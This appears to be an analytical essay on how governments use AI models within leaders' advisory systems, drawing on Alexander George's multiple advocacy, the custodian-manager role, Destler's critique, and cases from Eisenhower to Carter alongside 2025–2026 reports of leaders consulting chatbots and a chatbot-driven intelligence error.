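# Designing Advisory Systems for AI in Statecraft: Multiple Advocacy, Devil's Advocates and Competing Models

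## What is an advisory system, and where does AI enter it?

An advisory system is the set of people, offices and procedures through which a leader receives information, options and objections before deciding. In the United States, its centre is the National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947 to bring the president together with the heads of the defence and foreign affairs departments. Most governments have a counterpart, often a cabinet committee or a small staff in the leader's office. Political scientists have studied these systems for decades, largely because of their failures. Leaders have gone to war, or failed to see one coming, while people in their own government had evidence to the contrary.

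AI models now do part of this work. Most are large language models, which are trained to read and write text. Officials use them to summarise reports and draft papers, researchers are testing them on forecasts and negotiations, and some leaders put questions to them directly. The danger is that a government comes to rely on one source of judgement without having decided to. It might guard against that by consulting several models, having a red team (a group or model told to attack a plan) challenge its proposals, or requiring human officials to dissent. Whether these safeguards work depends partly on how people advise the powerful, which is an old question, and partly on the newer question of how models go wrong.

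### One decision, from first report to final choice

Suppose a hostile navy announces that it will turn back merchant ships bound for an allied port. The leader's government has to decide whether to escort the ships, impose sanctions, negotiate or wait.

Raw information arrives first, in satellite images of the warships, intercepted radio traffic, cables from embassies and calls from worried shipping firms. Intelligence analysts turn it into an assessment of a few pages, which might conclude that the blockading captains would probably not fire on an escorted convoy. The word "probably" matters a good deal, and it may reflect two intercepts and a disagreement between analysts, which a careful assessment records in a footnote or a statement of confidence.

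Agencies then write their papers. The defence ministry sets out what an escort would need, the foreign ministry reports which allies would support one, and the treasury estimates the cost of a closed port. Each ministry has its own interests and knows things the others don't. A coordinating staff combines the papers into a single list of options, and the principals (the ministers or department heads, with the military and intelligence chiefs) meet to argue over it. Someone may point out that the escort plan depends on a harbour that nobody has asked the owner for permission to use. After the meeting, the staff sends the leader a short memorandum with the options, a recommendation and, ideally, an honest account of who disagreed. The leader reads it, perhaps calls the principals in, and decides.

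In real crises, the stages run together and leaders call old friends for advice. But some compression of this kind happens everywhere, because no leader can read thousands of pages in a morning. So it matters a great deal who decides what to leave out, and whether anyone who knows what was left out can still reach the leader.

### Where a model can enter

AI most ordinarily enters an advisory system as a summariser, a model that condenses several analyses into the text a leader reads. In the blockade decision, it can work at any stage, from the intercepts to the final memorandum. The leader no longer sees what the summary left out, such as the footnote, the analyst's disagreement, or the two intercepts on which "probably" was based. Human staff also leave things out, but a minister can ask them why.

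Models can also draft the options, and the leader may then be unable to tell whose option it is. When a navy paper recommends escorts, an experienced reader knows that the navy favors naval missions and discounts the recommendation accordingly. A reader can't make that adjustment for a model's draft that an official has signed, because nothing in it shows that a model wrote it. Nor can the reader see which options the model never generated.

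In an incident at sea in the spring of 2026, an error passed through two of these steps. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Hindustan Times' retelling, *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started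 a war'*, officials looked at the underlying information only shortly before the planned operation and found that the identification was wrong.

CNN's account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not commented. If the account is right, the second use of AI did separate harm by making a chatbot's guess look like vetted intelligence. The officers received the guess in the standard format instead of in a chat window, where it would still have looked like a guess, so they had little reason to ask how it was produced.

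A forecasting model would give the blockade meeting a single number, say a 30 per cent chance that the other navy fires first, and the leader would no longer see the spread of opinion behind it. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion essay that illustrates this with the hunt for Osama bin Laden in 2011. President Obama's advisers had largely the same data on whether bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but their assessments differed. In the essay's hypothetical, an AI system blends their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent. If one adviser said 40 per cent and another said 80, a president who heard only a combined figure of 60 would not know to ask why they differed.

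Staffs have long had officers play the adversary in exercises, and a model can play this role too. In WBHM's *Is AI the future of America’s foreign policy?*, Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security foresees diplomats testing crisis responses on bots that simulate Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping. Stefan Heumann, who sits on a German parliamentary commission on AI, cautions in the same report that AI "won't magically solve our intelligence problems" on closed societies such as North Korea or Russia. A simulated admiral of the blockading fleet would sound just as fluent when evidence is lacking as when it is plentiful, so the leader would no longer see how little evidence supports its answers.

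The leader can also bypass the chain and ask a chatbot. The answer comes without the objections a rival department would have attached, and the departments may never learn that the leader asked.

### What a model's answer depends on

A large language model is a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then train it on worked examples and with scores for better and worse answers, until it follows instructions roughly as they want. It answers a question by adding one word or piece of a word at a time, each based on all the text before it. Choosing each one usually involves some chance. That is one reason chatbots can respond differently to identical questions, as the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler noted in an analysis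 cited in The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026).

Training gives a model leanings that affect its advice. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put tens of thousands of questions about deterrence and escalation to eight models. WBHM reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude chose force in fewer than 17 per cent of scenarios, while models from Meta, Alibaba and Google favoured escalation far more often, up to 45 per cent of the time. The advice also tended to be more aggressive for an imaginary American, British or French diplomat than for a Russian or Chinese one. Developers have since replaced those models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The lab's difficulty in explaining the results will probably last longer. Its director, Benjamin Jensen, said, "It's really difficult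 to know why it's calculating that." Two ministries using different models could bring opposite leanings to the blockade meeting without either minister knowing it.

Some effects of training are merely odd. When the lab's researchers asked one system about deterrence in the Arctic, its output included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Jensen attributes this to the system linking "deterrence" with law enforcement and "Arctic" with snow.

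The prompt, meaning the text a user types, also matters, as an episode in South Korean politics showed in October 2026. Critics had objected when President Lee Jae Myung brought the head of a new investigative agency into a Cabinet meeting, because the agency might one day have to investigate him. Lee posted an answer from Google's Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026), the answer said that the critics' position contradicted the law placing the agency under presidential authority. Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves. One asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agency's neutrality, and Gemini answered that it could make the agency seem less independent. Another, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of framing his question to get the reply he wanted.

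Both answers may well have been sound, because an arrangement can be lawful and still damage confidence. But each politician came away with support for a view they already held. According to Segye Ilbo's *李 “몰라서 제미나이 인용한 것 아냐”… 중수청 배석 반대론엔 “수준 낮은 주장*, Lee wrote the next day that he had quoted Gemini not out of ignorance but to make his critics feel how elementary their mistake was. By that account, he was using the model to argue against his critics, not to get advice.

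Users can also attach documents to a question, and many systems search a database or the web before they answer. This ties the answer more closely to evidence, but only to what someone supplied or the search found, and the model can still misread it. In the Chinese ship case, the chatbot had both public and secret material to work from.

### Leaders who already ask

In August 2025 Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". He asked questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Min reports in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* that critics replied that voters had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. Technology experts worried that he might base decisions on inaccurate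 information, and that sensitive state information might be used to train an American company's later models. An editorial in the newspaper Aftonbladet, quoted on Slashdot, accused him of having fallen for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis".

His press secretary, Tom Samuelsson, answered that nothing security-sensitive went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them more as a sounding board. This addresses the concern about leaks but not the complaint about reliability, since a sounding board can mislead even if it is given no secrets. Kristersson's two questions also differ in purpose. "What have others done?" is a request for information, which his staff could check. "Should we think the complete opposite?" makes the chatbot a devil's advocate, meaning a person, office or model assigned to argue against the prevailing view regardless of its own position.

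By 2026 other leaders were also talking about using AI. Emmanuel Macron told the broadcaster France 2 that he used it for many purposes but did not hand decisions over to it, according to Mail.ru's *Макрон признался, что регулярно пользуется ИИ-инструментами*. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* reports that Lee said before taking office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis. Donald Trump confirmed to reporters in September that he used AI. When they asked what for, he replied, "I don't wanna tell you that," according to The New Republic's *Trump Refuses to Say What Exactly He's Using AI For*.

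In October, TIME magazine reported on one way AI can enter an advisory system. According to Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026), TIME reported that Trump had spent hours in the White House putting questions to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, including how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Babel's *Time* attributes the story to an American official who was in the room. Grok's answer was that Maduro was a repressive and unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. US forces seized him weeks later, in January 2026, people did celebrate in the streets, and Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was a "genius". A regional specialist might have given the same answer and also discussed what would happen after the celebrations.

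The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. It also reports a letter in which two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, argue that the president's questions and the chatbots' answers are presidential records that the White House must preserve. Their demand matters to the advisory system because a conversation with a chatbot may leave nothing that anyone else in the government can read, whereas a defence ministry memorandum leaves copies and other officials can dispute it.

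Politicians who do not use chatbots may still read papers that AI has shaped. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025, according to a freedom-of-information reply described in Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). But a government spokesperson added that "a range of AI tools" supported the work the two ministers direct.

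### Two forms of single-source dependence

Single-source dependence occurs when a decision rests on one source of judgement, even if that judgement arrives through several channels. The problem is older than AI. For example, a leader may hear the same view from five ministers who all took it from the same intelligence assessment. AI adds two ways for this dependence to arise, and they call for different remedies.

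A government that depends on one AI supplier is at risk if the company withdraws its service, changes its terms or falls behind its rivals. If the company is foreign, its own government may also have a say. Such dependence can begin with a very low price. Min reports that in August 2025 OpenAI offered the entire US federal workforce a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for a nominal one dollar. The obvious remedy is a second contract, and the Pentagon uses models from several developers. Kristersson also had some of this protection, perhaps without planning it, because he used one American chatbot and one French one and could have kept using either if the other had shut down.

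He may not have been getting a second opinion, however, because a government can also depend on one pattern of judgement, which several suppliers may share. Developers train on overlapping text and reward similar kinds of answer, so their models may make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same questions and in the same direction. A new contract or a new label does not fix this. One former senior official told CNN, in a remark that Hindustan Times quotes, that the government's own systems for American analysts are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". In the blockade case, the intelligence agency's summariser, the foreign ministry's drafting tool and the leader's own chatbot might all lean towards the view that the hostile navy is bluffing. The principals would then have three papers that agreed, and would reasonably take the agreement as a reason for confidence.

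A government may suffer from either form without the other. One that buys from a single company, but whose officials know the region and contest every draft, is exposed to a contract dispute but much less to a shared misreading of the enemy. One with five suppliers and nobody willing to contradict their models has the opposite problem, which is harder to notice. The loss of a supplier is obvious because the system stops working, but when five models misjudge an admiral in the same way, officials see only agreement and end the discussion early.

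## How does multiple advocacy work, and what does it require?

Multiple advocacy is a remedy for agreement that comes too easily. Stanford political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed it in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, saying that leaders should organise disagreement before they need it. Advocates with comparable resources argue for competing options in front of the leader. A neutral official, the custodian-manager, keeps the debate balanced and complete and does not argue for a policy.

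### Why managed disagreement?

George wrote during Richard Nixon's first term, when Henry Kissinger ran foreign policy from the White House with a strong National Security Council staff. Central control had advantages, one of which George recorded in a note to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*. Only the US Army really wanted to keep biological weapons, yet the question had not reached the president because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. The White House ordered a study that helped bring the question to Nixon, who renounced the weapons.

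George complained that central managers tend to discourage or neutralise disagreements that a leader could use. They look for options free of any department's interest, but departments with an interest in a decision usually also have relevant knowledge. In the blockade decision, the navy may want the escort mission to help its budget, but it also knows which of its ships are in dry dock.

The opposite approach lets departments bargain until a policy emerges. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended a version of this, partisan mutual adjustment, in which each party adapts to the others' moves, sometimes without talking to them. But the strongest bargainer may not be the best informed, a point Henry Rowen, whom George quotes, made about government departments. Lindblom himself conceded that bargaining "in the wrong place at the wrong time" caused some of the worst of American government.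 If the defence ministry wins an argument because it has ten times the foreign ministry's staff, the leader still doesn't know which ministry's advice was better.

George described multiple advocacy as a mixed system. The departments remain advocates, as in bargaining, but someone at the centre sets the terms of the contest, and the leader makes the decision. Having a leader decide matters because conflict can paralyse a committee. Joseph Bower had simulated 58 budgeting committees, each with three Harvard business students, giving some committees shared goals and others conflicting ones. The committees had to decide unanimously or by majority. As George read the results, conflict helped solve the problem, but severe conflict made agreement less likely. George suggested that a leader who listened and then chose could keep the benefit of conflict and avoid the deadlock. This is plausible,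 but Bower had not tested it.

### Three conditions

Multiple advocacy needs advocates who are roughly matched in influence, competence, information, analytical staff and skill at bargaining and persuasion. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) summarises the argument that differing views on a staff do not guarantee that the president will hear the alternatives properly presented. George's idea of influence includes access to the president, the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and the ability to find allies in Congress or the press. By this standard a language model is a lopsided advocate, because it can have more information than anyone in the room but has no department to run and no allies.

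The leader also has to take part, because only the leader has the authority to keep the contest fair. No procedure can compel this. Pfiffner writes in *Policy Making in the Bush White House* (2008) that George W. Bush made some of his most important decisions without broad deliberation in the White House or Cabinet. David Mitchell argues in *Building Effective Advisory System* that presidents choose advisory systems to suit the way they process information, handle conflict and keep control, so prescribing multiple advocacy assumes that they can adapt to a system that may not fit them. That seems right, and chatbots make the problem worse, because a leader who dislikes argument can now get an articulate answer without any debate.

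Finally, the advocates need time to debate. George admitted that a fast, stressful crisis puts the most strain on multiple advocacy just when a balanced look at the options is most needed. He cited simulation experiments in which people under crisis conditions searched less for alternatives and considered fewer of them, although moderate stress could have the opposite effect. AI can reduce the hours that staff spend drafting papers, but the principals still need as long as before to argue about them.

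### The custodian-manager's job

George gave the job of custodian-manager to the president's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, now usually called the national security adviser. This official evens out resources between advocates. For example, if the treasury alone favours sanctions against the blockading navy and has two people working on them, the custodian-manager lends it analysts. The custodian-manager also brings in outsiders when nobody in the government will defend an option worth hearing, opens new channels of information, arranges independent tests of a plan's assumptions, and watches the process for signs of failure.

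George wanted the custodian-manager to stay out of four other roles that could conflict with the job: advising the president on policy, speaking publicly for existing policies, protecting the president's personal power, and carrying out decisions. An official who favours one option and also controls the agenda has a motive and the means to keep the others from getting a fair hearing. A spokesman who has just defended a policy on television will find it awkward to reopen the question.

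George cites McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser under John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. A source very critical of Bundy claimed that he favoured sending US troops into the Dominican Republic in 1965. George remarked that, if so, Bundy must have found it difficult to protect the president's options at the same time. Dwight Eisenhower's assistants came closer to the ideal. A former member of the National Security Council staff recalled that all but one lacked expertise in foreign or defence policy, and that they served as the president's agents in running the system.

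US practice has since moved in the opposite direction. The White House Transition Project's *National Security Advisor* (2024) describes the modern adviser as the president's most important source of foreign policy advice, a main channel for information in a crisis, and a conduit for papers between the president and the principals. George would have seen these jobs as incompatible for one person. An AI summariser that selects what stays in those papers also takes over some of the custodian-manager's work, usually without anyone having assigned it that role.

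### Nine malfunctions

George identified nine malfunctions in policy-making by studying American decisions on whether to commit to, intervene in or escalate a conflict, which he admitted were only one class of foreign policy decision. He defined a malfunction as the policy-making process failing to do something a rational decision-maker would do, such as look for alternatives or test a premise. Seven of the nine concern how advisers agree, disagree or keep quiet.

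Advisers may agree too readily on what the problem is and how to respond. Once they have defined a situation, only one course of action may seem possible. The political scientists Richard Snyder and Glenn Paige saw this danger in Harry Truman's decision to fight in Korea in June 1950. AI would probably make this worse, because a model usually answers within the framing of the question it receives, as the rival South Korean politicians found with Gemini. Staff can ask for other readings of the problem, but they are most likely to do so when they already doubt the first one.

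Advisers may also debate too narrow a range of options. James Thomson, who took part in the debate over Vietnam in 1964 and 1965, claimed that Johnson's advisers converged on bombing the North even though Johnson had asked for all the options. George noted that other sources suggested Johnson had made clear he did not intend to lose the South. Staff can disguise a narrow debate with "straw man" options, included only to make the favoured one look sensible. AI could ease this malfunction because a model can suggest more options in minutes, but it can produce straw man options just as quickly.

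Sometimes nobody will speak for an unpopular option, a malfunction that AI mostly does not fix. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey reportedly tried to stop the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965, and the White House shut him out of its inner councils for months. A model could have written Humphrey's brief without risking a career, but the brief would have lacked a vice-president's backing, and Johnson could have ignored it without consequence.

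Advisers may settle their differences in private and then confront the leader with a unanimous recommendation. This nearly happened in 1964, when supporters of the multilateral force, a proposed nuclear fleet with crews from several NATO countries, pressed Johnson to adopt it. Bundy intervened, in one account to protect the president's options, and in others because he secretly opposed the plan and had been waiting for the right moment. AI worsens this malfunction because staff can ask a model to reconcile three ministries' papers and get back a single smooth text, even if the ministries never discussed their disagreements.

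The advisory process can also malfunction when advisers agree among themselves that the leader must face a hard decision, but none of them tells the leader. Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, wrote that in November 1950 Truman's advisers feared General Douglas MacArthur's advance through North Korea would bring China into the war, but did not press the president to stop it. In George's more complicated account, the advisers' anxiety peaked around 9 November and then faded as Chinese forces broke contact, so by 21 November Secretary of State Dean Acheson was content to let MacArthur's offensive proceed. AI does not affect this malfunction, because a model generally answers the questions people ask it, and here nobody raises the question.

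A leader may also hear an adviser's objection but fail to have a qualified group examine it. AI could help by searching the files overnight for evidence on the objection, which would at least remove the excuse that there was no time. It would still be wise to show the result to the adviser who objected, because they may know why the files are misleading.

The last of the seven occurs when the leader is impressed by a consensus among the advisers but does not ask how firm it is or how they reached it. Arthur Schlesinger, who attended Kennedy's meetings on the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961, later wrote that those present had largely assumed there was a consensus. AI is likely to worsen this problem if the advisers draft their papers with models that make correlated errors.

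#### A single channel of information

Johnson's intervention in the Dominican Republic shows what can happen when a leader depends on one source of information. During the uprising of April 1965, he relied heavily on reports from the American embassy. George points out that Washington did not deliberately seek another source until 29 April, when it sent the former ambassador John Bartlow Martin. By then Johnson had decided to intervene openly and the operation was under way.

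The obvious remedy is redundancy, which works best when the channels' errors are unrelated. If three channels each miss one warning in five, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same warning once in 125 times. If all three get their facts from the same embassy, they will miss it together one time in five, and the leader is no better protected than with a single channel. Martin Landau, whom George cites, used the mathematics of redundancy to defend overlap between government agencies, though he accepted that someone still has to tell useful duplication from waste.

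An AI model that reads only the embassy's cables relies on the same channel of information as the officials who read them. It may pick up something that tired officials missed, but it has no access to what the ambassador did not report. Staff can open a new channel by giving the model material that no one in the capital had time to read, such as provincial newspapers, local radio transcripts or port records. That would have been useful in 1965, when a leader could wait days for a translation.

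Governments are more likely to use AI to summarise reports, which is less helpful. If every ministry's reports pass through one summariser before reaching the leader, the leader can end up relying on a single channel even when the government has many at lower levels. The false report about the Chinese ship showed how hard this is for those at the top to notice, because the chatbot's guess arrived in the format of ordinary intelligence. Officials discovered the mistake when they went back to the underlying information. AI therefore worsens this malfunction by default. It helps only if the government uses models to reach new sources and keeps another route open from those sources to the leader.

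#### Assumptions that only the advocates have tested

At the Bay of Pigs, the Central Intelligence Agency planned the landing and also judged whether it would work. The planners assumed that if the exiles lost the beach, they could escape to the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. Those mountains were about 80 miles away, beyond swamps. An outsider with a map could have pointed this out, but few outsiders had seen the plan.

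AI is better placed to ease this malfunction than any of the others. A model can list a plan's assumptions and compare each one with maps, past operations and earlier assessments. It can do this as readily for the tenth plan of the week as for the first. But how the check is organized matters more than the model itself. If the agency that wrote the plan also runs the model and selects its documents, the advocates are still checking their own work, and the leader may be more reassured than before. The same applies if the model that checks the plan also helped draft it. The custodian-manager would need to run the check, with access to material that the planners did not choose.

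Independent checking also depends on someone having done the analysis. In 1954 Eisenhower's advisers argued hard over whether to bomb the forces besieging the French at Dien Bien Phu, and the United States stayed out. George considers this an unusually vigorous and effective case of multiple advocacy, but he adds that information was remarkably poor throughout the government and that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for their claims. A detailed Army study of the difficulties seems to have reached Eisenhower only after he had decided. Good debate does not guarantee good evidence, and AI is better suited to supplying the evidence than the debate.

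### Destler's objections

The main critic of the design was I. M. Destler (1972), who replied in the same journal with *Comment*, on some of its "limits and costs". Destler, then at the Brookings Institution, thought that George had carefully defined the custodian-manager's role but paid very little attention to how the person in it would get the leverage to do the job. Cabinet secretaries have budgets, staffs and public standing. The custodian-manager, who can neither advise nor carry out policy, has only the president's confidence, yet must get those secretaries to share information with their rivals. Robert Cutler, the Eisenhower assistant who was George's example, seemed to Destler to have had far less influence than the role would need.

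Destler also considered how decisions are carried out. He quoted Kissinger's complaint that it was "nonsense" to believe that officials consistently follow presidential orders, and that he had to spend considerable time making sure they did. If the custodian-manager stays out of implementation, someone else has to do that work. Debate also makes the president's choice personal. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, had observed that a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between the people who gave it, and will be slow to overrule a Cabinet officer whose prestige is at stake. Destler preferred a team of presidential lieutenants under the secretary of state, made up mainly of senior State Department officials, who could respond to the president and still influence daily operations.

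In *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler* (1972), George defended multiple advocacy partly by adding cases. He had already cited Indochina, the multilateral force and the Cuban missile crisis, and he added the crises over the Formosa Straits in 1954–55, Quemoy in 1958 and Laos in 1961, in all of which multiple advocacy appeared to have helped curb questionable options. He also complained that Destler had not answered most of his criticisms of Nixon's system, including the drawbacks of so much centralisation, the limits of searching for "pure" options without advocates, and the adviser's conflicting roles. He worried that tight presidential control made policy-making more closed and strengthened the president against Congress.

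The cases are weaker evidence than they look. All of them count as successes because of something the United States did not do, so the credit depends on a guess about what a less argumentative government would have done. Hindsight is another problem. Two of George's students compared Kennedy's management of the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis against a psychologist's principles for leading group discussions, and found that he broke most of them in the first case and followed them in the second. They already knew which one had ended badly. (Whether better process produces better outcomes at all is a harder question, and George himself separated the quality of a decision from its results.)

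Destler had the stronger argument about leverage. He admitted that nobody could measure it or predict whether George's custodian-manager would survive in a bureaucracy. But an official is most likely to gain a president's confidence by giving good advice, and that is the first thing the custodian-manager has to give up.

### Ford's Economic Policy Board

Roger Porter was executive secretary of the Economic Policy Board, which coordinated economic advice under Gerald Ford. His 1980 book on the board distinguished multiple advocacy from centralised management and from "adhocracy", in which a president hands out tasks case by case. Time magazine later summarised his model as one of "honest brokers", senior aides who gather advice from each department with a stake in a decision, distil the main arguments and options, and let a few senior advisers debate in front of the president.

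Porter told William Syers in *Interview with Roger B. Porter* (1985) that he and the board's director, William Seidman, were its only staff, at a time when the National Security Council had 35 or 40 professionals. He said they had kept the staff small so that the other economic policymakers would feel less threatened. The two men relied on assistant secretaries in the departments, whose people staffed the task forces and wrote the options papers. The board then circulated drafts for comment and went around the table asking for improvements. Hugh Sidey, in *On the Inside Feeling the Pulse*, described 15 or 20 men gathering every morning in the Roosevelt Room.

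This partly answers Destler. The brokers gained cooperation by being too few to compete with the departments, and the daily meeting gave everyone a reason to attend. Head-to-head argument can also bring out political or substantive nuances that a president would otherwise miss, according to a participant in the symposium recorded in the Miller Center's *The Ford White House* (1977).

Still, Porter was judging his own office when he told Syers that it had achieved cabinet government "par excellence". He also gave a reason to doubt that others could copy it. The board could be collegial because no single personality dominated domestic policy, whereas Kissinger dominated foreign policy and continued to under Ford. Porter said that any system on paper must yield to the individuals who work in it. Economic policy also usually moves more slowly than a naval crisis.

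Porter and Seidman needed the departments because two people could not write all the board's options papers themselves. With capable AI models, two people could now produce a full set in a morning. That would save a great deal of work, but it would also remove the main reason to consult officials who know the subject and might object.

### Carter, Vance and Brzezinski

Jimmy Carter's first two years in office are a closer test because they concern foreign policy. In his 1988 doctoral thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Alexander Moens judged that Carter's early system came close to George's design. Moens examined four issues: proposals for deep cuts in the SALT II arms talks with the Soviet Union, the war in the Horn of Africa, the opening of full relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. His later book, *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (1990),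 uses the same four cases to trace how Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, moved from broker to advocate.

George's theory would blame that move for the system's decline, but Moens traced the breakdown to the custodian's disregard for the free flow of information and open participation among the advisers. He found that advocacy itself did less harm than George had feared, and that the custodian's diplomacy and public speaking did not need a strict ban. When the other advisers agreed too much, the custodian could even improve the process by joining the debate, as long as his advice did not become the rule. Pfiffner similarly argues that an honest broker may advise the president as long as this does not unfairly undercut other people's advice. He warns that when a broker does become an advocate, the president has to make sure that every legitimate view gets a hearing, and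 that staff who distrust the broker will find back channels.

*The Thinker, the Doer and the Decider*, a thesis on Carter's administration, argues that his insistence on a range of advice set off the struggle between Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, and that he could neither manage their conflicting views nor form a clear strategy. This fits Moens's account, because a broker who restricts information does more damage when the leader can't control the competition among advisers. George had already made the leader's participation a condition of multiple advocacy.

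Moens's most important finding for AI is that, contrary to what the theory claimed, multiple advocacy did not produce multiple options when Carter's advisers did not differ widely in their opinions. He recommended that presidents insist on a reasonable range of views when they make appointments. A government that wants advice from several models faces the same problem with less information, because it often doesn't know a model's leanings in advance, as it usually would a minister's views. Even if the custodian-manager gave every model the same data and an equal hearing, the leader might still have only one opinion to consider.

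## Do formal or collegial structures guard better against a single source?

Carter's advisers could not give him options that none of them believed in, but the way meetings and paperwork are organized affects how much of the existing disagreement a leader hears. In his 1974 book *Managing the White House*, Richard Tanner Johnson classified the arrangements American presidents had used as formalistic, competitive or collegial. George later applied these types to foreign policy, as Haney (2005) recounts in *Foreign-Policy Advising*.

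### Three ways to arrange advisers

In a formalistic system such as Dwight Eisenhower's, advisers report upwards through a hierarchy, each speaks for one department, and staff turn the results into orderly papers for the president. In the blockade decision, the navy's estimate would reach the president through the defence department, and a captain who disagreed with it would have no right to telephone the White House. This saves the president time and gives every department a chance to be heard. But if someone in the hierarchy loses or softens a warning, the president has few other ways to learn of it. Under Ronald Reagan, the national security adviser reported to the president's counsellor, Edwin Meese. The journalist Bob Schieffer, in *Advice and dissent; what LBJ could have learned from Ike*, recalls that advisers' recommendations ended up in Meese's "bottomless briefcase".

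Franklin Roosevelt's system was competitive. He gave aides overlapping assignments and let them fight, and they talked to him more than to one another. Conflicting reports reached him with little filtering, so he could catch one aide's omission by asking another. But only the president sees the whole picture in such a system, and the government depended on Roosevelt's judgement to make sense of the reports. Elizabeth Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, describes the system as famously chaotic, with most of the authority in Roosevelt's own hands. When Harry Truman took over in 1945, he was "totally unbriefed" on Roosevelt's complex policy towards the Soviet Union, and he relied too heavily on his advisers.

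In John F. Kennedy's collegial system, advisers work as a team and question each other across departmental lines. The president hears their arguments instead of a summary. The main danger is that people who like and respect each other stop objecting, which the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink and saw in the Bay of Pigs decision. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, note that advisory groups can also appear frozen in inaction. A collegial system may also involve fewer advisers than its name suggests. According to American Foreign Relations' *National Security Council: The Kennedy and Johnson Years*, Kennedy mostly abandoned larger meetings and preferred to work with his White House adviser.

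In practice, presidents mix the types. Haney found that they built hybrids to handle crises, and Pfiffner cites William Newmann's argument that most presidents start with a fairly formal process and end up listening to a few trusted people. A government can therefore come to depend on a single source over a term while its organisation chart stays the same.

### Eisenhower in 1954 and Johnson in 1965

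Pfiffner also cites Meena Bose, who compared Eisenhower's system with Kennedy's looser one in a 1998 book and judged Eisenhower's superior. The best-known evidence for Eisenhower's system comes from Burke and Greenstein's *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989), which used declassified records and interviews with participants to compare how two presidents were advised when their allies in Vietnam were close to defeat. Eisenhower kept American forces out of the French war in 1954, after the debate over Dien Bien Phu that George had praised. Lyndon Johnson sent troops in force in 1965 to save the government of South Vietnam. As Schieffer points out, Burke and Greenstein were judging the quality of the advice, not whether either president made the right decision.

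Both presidents heard their aides argue intensely for and against intervention. EBSCO's *Meeting Between the President and His Advisors* names George Ball, the under-secretary of state, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, as the opposing advisers in Johnson's 1965 debate. So the presence of a dissenter cannot explain the difference.

Burke and Greenstein credit Eisenhower's structure with drawing out conflicting views and making the group consider them explicitly. Eisenhower said the only way to be sure you had done your best was to gather everyone with a definable responsibility and "listen to them debate". Johnson's approach narrowed his options. John McCone, his CIA director, recorded that the president wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering". Burke and Greenstein conclude that this dampened the exchange of views, though it did not end all disagreement.

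Eisenhower deserves some of the credit. He had been a military planner for most of his career and, in Schieffer's account, had a professional's appreciation of staff. Haney takes Burke and Greenstein to show that structure may matter a good deal to how a president decides, but that personal style and the political climate matter too. Two cases cannot separate these influences, because Eisenhower both chose the structure and ran the meetings. The label "formalistic" is a little misleading, since he combined orderly papers with argument in meetings, which a collegial system is supposed to provide.

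Other explanations of 1965 put even more weight on the leader. Logevall argues in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* that outside pressures did not force Johnson into a large war. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, Johnson's former deputy national security adviser attributes the decision mainly to the president's passion for domestic policy. On 30 June 1965 a rent subsidy bill almost failed, and the bills on voting rights and Medicare were due for final negotiation in Congress at the end of July. If Johnson decided on Vietnam with those bills in mind, a better-run National Security Council would have improved the arguments he heard without changing what he cared about most.

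The right structure may depend on the president. Paul Kowert argued that "open" presidents such as Eisenhower do best with conflicting advice, while others, such as Reagan, are more comfortable with consensus and a smaller circle. ’t Hart, in *Reluctant Customers*, called Kowert's book "clever but ultimately unsatisfactory". Even if Kowert is right about what makes presidents comfortable, a single source is hardest to notice in a small circle that agrees.

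### The same advisers under two presidents

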